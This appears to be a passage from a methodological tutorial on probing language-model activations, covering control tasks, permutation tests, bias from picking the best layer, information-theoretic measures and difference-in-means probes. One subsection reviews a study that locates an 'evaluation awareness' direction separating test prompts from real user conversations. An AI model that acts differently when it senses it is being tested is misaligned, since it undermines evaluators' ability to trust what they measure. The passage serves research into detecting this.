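If the variance of the predictions is a fifth of the variance of the true values, the control R² is −0.2, and a real R² of 0.6 gives a selectivity of 0.8. A probe that overfits the random values more will make more variable predictions on the test data, which pushes the control R² further below zero and raises selectivity, even though selectivity is meant to be lower for such a probe.

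It makes sense here to ignore the control and report the real R². At the end of training, a probe on the best layer of Pythia-1B reached 0.89 for how common a token is, but only 0.18 for how much the token two places back adds to the prediction of the current one. The train-test split already prevents the probe from looking up whole pairs and triples, but the probe can still look up their parts, because Wang and colleagues kept only test pairs whose two tokens both occurred in training. A control for this would assign each token a random number and give each pair the sum of its tokens' numbers.

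Two other properties had negative selectivity throughout training, for a different reason. They were a word's distance from its grammatical parent and the number of steps between the word and the root of the sentence. For these properties, the training and test data did share words, so the control probe could memorise a label for each word. The real labels were harder to predict because the same word can be close to its parent in one sentence and far from it in another.

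Negative selectivity in such a case means that random word labels are easier to read from the activations than the real property, not that the network fails to represent the property. For a property that depends on context, comparing the probe with a guesser that gives each word its most common real label is more useful, since that is the best that lookup could do on the real task. Changes in selectivity can still be informative. Selectivity rose steadily over training for both properties, and because the control scores hardly moved, the rise must have come from the scores on the real tasks.

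### Random directions

One can also keep the labels and randomise the probe. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an activation direction that separates test questions from ordinary use in six open models. To find it, they averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They scored other prompts by their position along this direction. In separating 100 real user conversations from 100 questions from an honesty benchmark, the best layer of every model had an AUROC above 0.7.

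As a control, Heidari and colleagues drew directions at random from all possible directions. These had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer, so they conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

The average AUROC over many random directions is 0.5 however different the two sets of prompts are, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The average is therefore no evidence that random directions fail to separate the prompts. The spread is more informative. It was small, which rules out the possibility that nearly any direction would separate them.

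Random directions are a weak baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/64. Even if the two classes were ten standard deviations apart along the best direction, they would be only about 0.16 apart along a typical random direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.54, assuming that the activations vary equally in all directions. A direction that picked up topic, length or formatting would beat the random directions just as easily, and user conversations differ from benchmark questions in all of these. A stricter control would keep the 16 differences but reverse the sign of a random half of them before averaging. The resulting directions would come from the same activations but lack the consistent contrast between user and evaluator.

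Random directions were more useful in the study's second analysis. The researchers had another model grade how openly each response mentioned being tested, and correlated these grades with the scores along their direction. The strongest correlation at any layer of any model was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. Random directions, also taken at their best layer, reached 0.134 in that model. In four of the six models, random directions gave stronger correlations than the researchers' direction. Without this comparison, readers might have taken some of these correlations for weak but real effects.

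### What shuffled labels are good for

A permutation test shows which scores could arise by chance. It shuffles the labels across examples, reruns the whole procedure, records the held-out score and repeats this B times. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels gives a p-value, by the same formula as for randomly reset networks.

The test is valid only if the shuffled units are independent. If 500 prompts come from 20 templates, shuffling their labels one by one treats them as 500 independent cases. The shuffled scores will then tend to lie too close to chance, and an unremarkable real score will look significant. Shuffling labels between whole templates is better.

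Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether their probes transferred better between tasks of the same kind, such as two arithmetic tasks. In LLaMA, the average AUROC was 0.710 for pairs of the same kind and 0.654 for other pairs. The 600 ordered pairs come from only 25 tasks, and pairs that share a task aren't independent, so Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the kind labels among the 25 tasks 100,000 times. No shuffle produced a difference as large as the observed one in either model.

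Shuffled labels also help to find mistakes in the procedure. Probes trained on them should have an average AUROC close to 0.5, and if it is clearly higher, information about the test labels must be leaking into training. For example, someone might pick the 50 coordinates that correlate best with the label in the full dataset and only then split off a test set. The probe would then beat chance even on shuffled labels, provided the shuffling comes before the selection. A prompt duplicated across the training and test sets is harder to catch. Shuffling row by row assigns labels to the two copies independently, so the control stays at chance although the real probe benefits from the copy. The control reveals this problem only if both copies get the same shuffled label.

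### Picking the best layer

A common kind of leak is to try a probe at every layer and report the one with the best test score. The resulting bias is easy to work out for a model with 32 layers, none of which carries information about the label, and a test set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

At any one layer, every ordering of the 100 scores is then equally likely. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the AUROC has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

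√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)) = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the layers were independent, the best one would therefore have an average AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 ≈ 0.62, even with no signal to detect.

Significance tests have the same problem. A single layer needs an AUROC of about 0.595 to be significant at the 5% level. With 32 independent layers, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold by luck is 81%. Requiring an AUROC of about 0.67 from the best layer would bring this chance back down to 5%.

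Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes and their scores aren't independent. The average best score by chance is therefore between 0.5 and 0.62. A permutation test can find it without assuming how similar the layers are. The test shuffles the labels once, trains probes at all 32 layers on the same shuffled labels and keeps only the best score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of best chance scores to compare with the best score on the real labels.

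Heidari and colleagues picked their best layers by test score, but lucky picks can't explain their result. With 100 prompts in each class, the standard deviation of AUROC at chance is 0.041, so an AUROC of 0.7 is nearly five standard deviations above chance. That score may still overstate how well the chosen layer would do on new prompts.

The bias disappears if the test data are not used to make the choice. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the strength of the penalty on large weights this way. They divided the questions into five parts and, for each part, chose the penalty by cross-validation on the other four before scoring the probe on the held-out part. One can choose a layer in the same way.

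## Objections to selectivity and the information-theoretic alternatives

Selectivity assumes that a probe's accuracy comes partly from what the activations encode and partly from what the probe itself has learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected this distinction in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the year after Hewitt and Liang introduced selectivity. They advised researchers to use the most accurate probe they could train, however complex.

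### Probing as measuring information

Their argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a label T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 16 has 4 bits. Knowing the activation R lowers the uncertainty to H(T|R), and the difference is the mutual information:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

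In this view, the purpose of probing is to estimate I(T;R). Nobody knows the true probabilities of the labels given an activation, so H(T|R) is out of reach. But a probe outputs probabilities of its own, and from these one can compute its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. This equals

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so

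I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

In the English data, for example, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits per word, and a probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech. A worse probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, would have shown only that they contain at least 3.11 bits. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, so keeping a probe simple only loosens it.

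Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict the label only to the extent that the activations contain information about it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the same formula:

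cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because I(T;R) is high, which depends on the activations, or because the KL is low, which depends on how well the probe has learned the task. These two sources are distinct, although nobody can measure either exactly. The distinction only partly answers the objection, because a low KL means that the probe predicts about as well as the activations allow, which is what Pimentel and colleagues want from a probe.

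### No more information than the sentence

The weak point of the proposal is mutual information itself, as its authors were the first to show. The data-processing inequality states that no function c can add information:

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R))

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two words in any two sentences have exactly the same activation, the activations can't contain less either, because one could in principle work out the sentence from the activation. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption. If we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so an exact coincidence is practically impossible.

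Under this assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information about the task as the sentence does. This holds for every layer of any network that gives different inputs different activations, which even untrained networks usually do. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that using mutual information to look for syntax in activations is "nonsensical", since we know the answer in advance.

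Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw the more convincing conclusion that mutual information is the wrong measure. An arbitrary serial number for each sentence would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, but it would be useless to a probe. Training changes how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and end by calling for a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction".

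### Control functions and gain

They also propose a replacement for the control task. It keeps the real labels and changes the activations with a control function c, which removes the context. The function first maps an activation to its word type and then looks up a fixed vector for that type. "Love" has different activations in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", but c gives both the same vector. The gain is the information that this removes:

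G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

To estimate it, one trains one probe on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, then subtracts the first cross-entropy from the second.

Pimentel and colleagues did this in eleven languages with two kinds of fixed vector. One was fastText, which learns word vectors from large amounts of text and builds them partly from letter sequences. The other was a one-hot code, which gives each word an arbitrary identifier. For each input, they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the best. The table shows the results for three of the languages in bits per word.

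| Language | Entropy of parts of speech | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

For part-of-speech labels, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues infer that a word alone usually determines its part of speech, which makes these labels a poor test of what a network does with context. For dependency labels, such as subject or object, BERT's gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 0.55 bits.

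They describe this as at most 12% more information than the control, but the 12% is a share of the labels' total entropy of 4.48 bits. The gain is 16% of the 3.48 bits that the fastText probe extracted, and it removes over half of the uncertainty that fastText left (from 1.00 bit down to 0.45). Compared with the one-hot code, BERT had a positive gain in every language on both tasks, up to 34% of the entropy.

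Some of these estimates are impossible as amounts of information. The gain can't be negative, because the activation determines the word. FastText also can't contain more information than the one-hot code, which identifies the word, but the fastText probe had the lower cross-entropy in every language on both tasks. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. If so, their estimates also reflect how easily a probe can learn from each input, which their theory leaves out.

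Selectivity turns out to depend on nothing else. Suppose we measure it in bits, as the cross-entropy on random labels minus the cross-entropy on real ones. A word's random label never changes, and the activation determines the word, so the activation leaves no uncertainty about the random label. The control cross-entropy is therefore just the probe's own shortfall on the random labels, KL_c, and

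selectivity in bits = KL_c − KL − H(T|R)

The last term is the same for every probe and, by the argument above, for every layer, so any difference in selectivity comes from how much further the probe falls short on random labels than on real ones. Pimentel and colleagues are right that selectivity doesn't measure how much information the activations contain, but it is worth keeping because it compares how easily the probe learns real and random labels.

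Zhu and Rudzicz instead find that selectivity and gain both approximate mutual information with nearly the same error. They assume that the random labels are independent of the activations, which holds for labels shuffled example by example but not for labels tied to words. Their experiments also show little agreement between the two measures. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, the rank correlation was only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high because correlations were just as low between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of one of the measures.

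### One label for "love"

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere. This removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary, so a lookup table becomes the best possible probe.

As a result, lookup can be more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. Giving each word its most frequent tag correctly labels 89.9% of Penn Treebank tokens, but Hewitt and Liang's MLP got 92.8% of the random tags right. Control accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of the real score memorisation explains, so subtracting it to get selectivity doesn't isolate the rest.

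The control still tests, as intended, whether a probe can store an arbitrary label for each word. If the random label of "love" changed unpredictably between sentences, no probe could learn it. Drawing a label for each pair of neighbouring words would add ambiguity, but it would test whether the probe can memorise pairs.

They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though people learn a language partly by memorising words. But if the probe itself has memorised a table of tags from its labelled training data, its score is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

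They also reinterpret the MLP's tendency to tag "Systems" as a plural in company names, arguing that the more accurate probe is less likely to misrepresent the activations overall. But the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, so this argument is weak.

### Control accuracy depends on the activations

A different objection came from an attempt to build a probe that learns as little as possible by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave GPT-2, a small language model, a sentence followed by one of its words, and had it predict a special token that stood for that word's part of speech. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text.

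They compared this method with an MLP and logistic regression on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

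The two controls lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. On the untrained network, prompting is barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. But on the trained network, it has the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression.

Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to Hewitt and Liang's claim that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". If that were true, the same probe should do equally well on random tags with any network, but all three did much worse on the untrained network.

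The claim is too strong, as Hewitt and Liang's own results had already shown. Their linear probe did better on the random tags with an untrained LSTM than with either of ELMo's layers, the reverse of the result for GPT-2. A likely reason for the difference is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2. Li and colleagues also trained their probes for only one pass through the data, which may be too short to memorise labels from activations that are hard to fit.

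Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations it reads. Comparing the selectivity of two probes is still fair when they read the same activations, because both have the same access to word identity. Comparisons between layers or networks are less reliable, as ELMo's two layers showed. Despite the objection, high control accuracy is still a warning about the probe's capacity to memorize. The prompting probe could store labels for most of the words in its input, even if it relied on GPT-2 to distinguish them.

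### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. That is 1 bit at 50%, 0.014 bits at 99% and 6.6 bits at 1%. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

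With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first few labels at full cost, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. They use it to encode the next block of labels, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

online code length = t₁ log₂ K + the cost of each later block under the probe trained on the earlier blocks

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. Suppose Alice has 400 prompts, half of them harmful. The first 50 labels take 1 bit each. If the next 50 take 0.6 bits each, the next 100 take 0.3 and the last 200 take 0.1, the total is 50 + 30 + 30 + 20 = 130 bits instead of 400. A probe that needed more examples to reach the same final accuracy would have a longer code. The method doesn't require anything to recur between training and test data, so it also works for labels on whole prompts.

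With the other code, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Weights take few bits to send if the prior makes them likely or if Alice can send them imprecisely. Training minimises the total number of bits for weights and labels, and prunes units that save fewer bits on the labels than their weights take to send.

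Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers. The table gives test accuracy and online code length. Encoding the tags as if all were equally likely would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Activations | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Code for real tags (kilobits) | Code for random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
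| ELMo, input vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags need more than five times as many bits. The variational code gives similar ratios and shows that the random tags need a larger probe. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, training kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random ones. This agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that ten hidden units are enough for real parts of speech.

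On the input vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags because these vectors identify the word but carry no context, so a probe can predict a tag fixed by the word more accurately than one that depends on the sentence. Voita and Titov say that accuracy gives the wrong answer here and code length the right one, but accuracy isn't really wrong. Code length also shows that the random tags take more effort to learn. (They describe the random code as twice as long, but the ratio is about 1.7.)

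Code length is also more stable than accuracy. Which of ELMo's two layers was more accurate depended on the random seed used to train the probe, but the first layer had the shorter code for every seed. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another experiment, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% for an untrained one, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long. The variational and online codes don't always agree, however. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for the untrained second layer than for the trained one, while the online code was longer.

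In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the variational code depends on the prior, and that a researcher can choose a prior that favours some probes over others. They prefer to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes instead of combining the two in one number. One of their complexity measures is a probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels. They show that if one wanted only simple probes, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging would be the one-hot code, because a very simple probe can hardly use anything except the word's identity.

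Code length directly penalises a probe for every label it memorises, whereas selectivity can only do so indirectly. Code length has a related limitation, though, because a short code doesn't show that the probe uses context. ELMo's input vectors, which contain no contextual information, shorten the code from about 5,100 to 173 kilobits. Description-length probes remain in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

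### Usable information

Mutual information ignores effort because it allows any conceivable method of prediction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the predictor to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. H_V(T|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach from the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without it. The V-information is

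I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. It is proportional to R² if V contains only linear predictions of a number, with Gaussian errors of fixed variance.

Processing can increase V-information, so the argument that activations contain nothing new no longer applies. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from it. Decryption creates usable information, and a network's layers can do the same for a linear probe. In the Othello network, the activations contain the colour of a stone, but a linear probe can only partly use it.

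To use V-information, researchers must specify a family of probes, but they still have to decide which family to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Memorised word labels also count as usable information if the family can store them. An MLP that can look up every word will yield high V-information for both real and random tags, so a control task is still useful for checking what a family can store.

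Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information approaches the true value as the number of examples grows, but more slowly for more flexible families. On its own training data, a linear probe with more dimensions than prompts and no limit on its weights would appear to extract a full bit about a balanced yes-or-no label, even if its inputs contained no information about the label. Using the cross-entropy on held-out prompts avoids this and gives a lower bound on the V-information, because another probe in the family may predict better.

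In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure the information that a learner can extract after seeing N labelled examples. They concede that the 2020 analysis described only the limit of unlimited data, in which there is no point in using a pretrained network. The new measure can be negative. Suppose a learner has to predict one fair coin from another, unrelated one, and initially assigns probability 2/3 to their matching. Its average loss is 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the other coin, so the measure is −0.085 bits. Similarly, when labelled data were very scarce, probes on BERT predicted labels worse than the labels' overall frequencies did. As N grows, the measure approaches V-information for the chosen family.

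This line of work ended up close to the position it set out to refute, since both now concern how easily a limited probe can learn a property. Researchers still use V-information to compare networks, as in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), partly because mutual information is hard to estimate.

### What activations add to a baseline

None of these measures shows how much of the information a probe extracts comes from the word and how much comes from its context. Researchers often try to separate the two by subtracting the score of a probe on the input vectors from the score of a probe on the activations, but this can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose a label records two independent yes-or-no facts, one determined by the word and the other by the context, and the activation keeps only the second. Each probe then extracts 1 bit,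 so the difference is zero, even though the activation provides the fact that the word does not.

The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One reads the baseline vector B joined to the activation R, and the other reads B joined to a vector of zeros:

conditional score = score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

In the example, the first probe extracts 2 bits and the second 1 bit, so the activation gets credit for 1 bit. With mutual information, the two ways of subtracting give the same result because the activation determines the word, so Pimentel and colleagues could estimate their gain without joining the vectors. With a linear probe, the results can differ because the activation may contain the word's identity in a form that the probe can't extract.

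Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit a question that selectivity had left open: which of ELMo's two layers better represents parts of speech. With linear probes and simple subtraction, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When both probes were also given the input vectors, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's deficit was information that the input vectors already contained. But the second layer did not overtake the first on any of the five properties they tested, so its higher selectivity did not mean that it represented parts of speech better. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available in the input vectors fades, while the part that comes from context persists into deeper layers.

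For probes that label whole prompts, the baseline could be a list of the words in each prompt. But joining this list to the activation gives the probe many more weights to fit, and a few hundred prompts may be too few to fit them. The larger probe could then score worse on held-out prompts than the baseline alone, even if the activations contain information that the words don't.

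## How a difference-in-means probe works

A difference-in-means probe uses the labels only to sort the training activations into two groups, then averages each group and takes the difference between the averages as its direction. This avoids the fitting that makes larger probes need more examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used such probes in *The Geometry of Truth* to tell true statements from false ones and called them mass-mean probes. Li and Kim (2026) applied them to 25 language models in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

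### From two averages to a classifier

For harmful and harmless prompts, the procedure is:

1. Average the activations of the harmful training prompts to get μ⁺ and those of the harmless ones to get μ⁻.
2. Subtract one from the other to get the direction θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
3. Score a new activation x by its dot product with this direction, θ·x.
4. Choose a threshold and classify the prompt as harmful if its score is higher.

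Fitting the probe takes one pass through the data. It uses no random seed and has no penalty strength to tune, but the researcher still has to choose the layer and token position.

The natural threshold is the score of m = (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, the midpoint between the averages. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with averages of (3, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 3) for harmless ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and m is (2, 3). A new prompt with activation (2.6, 5) scores 2 × 2.6 = 5.2, which is above the midpoint's score of 4, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

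With this threshold, the probe always picks the class whose average is closer to x, because

|x − μ⁻|² − |x − μ⁺|² = 2θ·(x − m)

With more than two classes, the probe still averages each class and assigns x to the nearest average. The classifier remains linear because the nearest average μₖ is the one with the highest value of μₖ·x − |μₖ|²/2, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus an offset.

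Marks and Tegmark instead centre their data by subtracting the overall average from every activation, then put the threshold at zero. If the classes are equally large, the overall average is the midpoint between the class averages, so the threshold is the same. But with 900 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, the overall average is a tenth of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one. If the classes are two standard deviations apart, a threshold there flags 42% of harmless prompts, compared with 16% at the midpoint. The choice of threshold doesn't affect AUROC.

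Li and Kim centre activations separately for each token. For whole sentences, they read the activation at the final punctuation mark and subtract the average over sentences that end in the same mark, so the probe can't exploit the difference between a full stop and a question mark. The centred activation may still contain information about the earlier words.

The vector θ also has a meaningful length, since adding it to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful one. Researchers add multiples of such vectors to a model's activations to steer its behaviour. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the difference in means as a widely used way to estimate these vectors.

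### Correcting for correlated noise

The line between the two averages isn't always the best direction for classification. In the two-coordinate example, suppose that within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The probe uses only the first coordinate, x₁, because θ = (2, 0). Its separation, the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, is 2.00. If the scores within each class are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

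As in the earlier example with prompt length, the second coordinate, x₂, is useless by itself but can cancel noise in x₁. When x₂ is 1 above its average, x₁ tends to be 0.8 above its class average, whatever the label. Scoring prompts by x₁ − 0.8x₂ removes this predictable part. The gap between the class averages is still 2, but the variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The separation rises to 2/0.6 = 3.33 and the AUROC to 0.99.

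For any number of coordinates, the corrected direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate within a class and the covariance of each pair. To estimate it, one subtracts from each training activation the average of its own class and then pools the two classes. In the example, w is (5.56, −4.44), which points in the same direction as (1, −0.8).

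The corrected probe's direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction with the greatest separation. Whitening, a change of coordinates that multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), makes the noise uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Separation then depends only on the gap between the averages, which is widest along the line that joins them. The corrected probe is therefore a plain difference-in-means probe in whitened coordinates, as Marks and Tegmark show in an appendix.

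The correction helps only if the correlations in the noise stay the same. The table shows the separation of both probes, with AUROC in brackets, on data where the correlation has changed. Neither probe was retrained on this data.

| Correlation in the new data | Plain probe | Corrected probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 2.00 (0.92) | 3.33 (0.99) |
| 0 | 2.00 (0.92) | 1.56 (0.87) |
| −0.8 | 2.00 (0.92) | 1.17 (0.80) |

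At a correlation of −0.8, subtracting 0.8x₂ adds noise instead of cancelling it. The two probes perform equally well at a correlation of 0.4, half the training value. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected probe only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and use the plain probe on other datasets.

The plain probe stays at 0.92 because the difference between the averages lies along a single coordinate. If the difference were (2, 1), the probe's separation would be 1.75 at a correlation of 0.8 and 3.73 at −0.8. Its performance can therefore also change with the noise, although the probe was never tuned to cancel a particular pattern of noise.

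### When logistic regression finds the same direction

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the corrected direction if both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix and the training data are unlimited. Under these conditions, the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is harmful is exactly w·x plus a constant, which is the form that logistic regression assumes. (Their theorem fixes the length of the weight vector at one, which would generally change the best direction. The result holds for ordinary logistic regression, which leaves the length free.)

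The plain and corrected directions coincide only if θ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying θ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) makes the same point about classifiers that ignore correlations, and gives an example in which the correction triples the separation and reduces the error rate from 30.9% to 6.7%.

In practice, the penalty on large weights puts a logistic regression probe somewhere between the two directions. If the penalty is very strong, the weights stay close to zero and the probe points along θ, so a difference-in-means probe is an extreme case of logistic regression. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights also goes along θ if the classes are equally large. As the penalty weakens, the probe in the example turns from (1, 0) towards (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away.

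With few examples, the corrected probe can't be computed directly because the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. After subtracting the class averages, 450 activations span at most 448 dimensions, so in a model with a width of 3,584, the matrix has many directions with no variance. A common substitute for the inverse, the pseudo-inverse, ignores those directions, but it still gives huge weights to directions whose variance looks tiny only because the sample is small. According to *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021), Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that the resulting classifier can be as bad as random guessing.

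*Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) points out that Bickel and Levina's proof doesn't apply to covariance estimates with positive variance in every direction, which can be produced by adding a small constant to each variance. Their alternative was the independence rule, which keeps the variances and sets all correlations to zero. It weights each coordinate by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance. This is the same as dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within a class and then using a plain difference-in-means probe.

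### Overfitting without optimisation

A difference-in-means probe can overfit even though it has no optimiser to search for accidental patterns. Suppose the labels are random, each class has n training examples, and the noise is isotropic with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. The true class means are then identical, but the estimated means differ because each of their coordinates has variance 1/n. Each coordinate of their difference, θ, has variance 2/n, so the squared length of θ is about 2d/n.

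Projected onto the direction of θ, the two class averages are exactly as far apart as θ is long. The standard deviation within a class is still about 1, so

separation on the training data ≈ √(2d/n)

For d = 4,096 and n = 200, this is 6.4, which gives an AUROC of practically 1. On new examples, the scores have the same distribution for both labels, so the probe performs at chance.

The probe separates its training examples because each one contributed to its own class average. An activation's squared length is about d, so its contribution to the average shifts its own score by about d/n = 20.5 towards its class. The noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 6.4, so the shift is 3.2 standard deviations in each class. The probe is less flexible than the linear classifiers in Cover's theorem because it has only one possible direction for a given set of labels, but in this many dimensions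 that direction separates the classes under almost any labelling.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, demonstrated the same effect with a more elaborate linear classifier. They drew two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the classifier separated them clearly. It separated them just as well after they shuffled the labels and retrained it. Their permutation test uses the separation on the training data, so it can detect a difference between the classes without held-out data, but it can't estimate how well the probe will do on new examples.

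The result of this test can depend on how separation is measured. When Wei and colleagues compared two distributions with equal averages but different spreads, the distance between the projected averages was not significant, but the same distance divided by its estimated standard error, as in a t-test, was. The second result correctly showed that the distributions differed, but not that their averages did. Harmful and harmless prompts could easily differ in spread if one set covers more topics.

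Li and Kim usually fit a probe to 1,600 sentences, test it on others, and repeat this 100 times with different random samples. They count a probe as successful only if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. They chose this margin after testing probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical. There is nothing to detect at that token, and the differences in accuracy ranged from −2.62 to 1.65 points.

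Noise in the averages also hurts a probe when the labels are real. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that small errors in each coordinate can add up until a classifier does no better than guessing, even if the classes are perfectly separable. For isotropic noise and equally large classes, their analysis amounts to

separation on new data ≈ Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/n)

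where Δ is the separation that a probe with the exact averages would have. For Δ = 2 and the values of d and n above, the result is only 0.60. The AUROC on new data is then 0.66 instead of 0.92, although the training data show a separation of 6.7. Raising it to 0.90 would take about 9,400 examples per class.

Fan and Fan's remedy is to keep only the coordinates whose averages clearly differ between the classes. This helps if most coordinates carry no information about the label, as the review *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) notes. The method seems less suited to language models if they spread a property over many coordinates.

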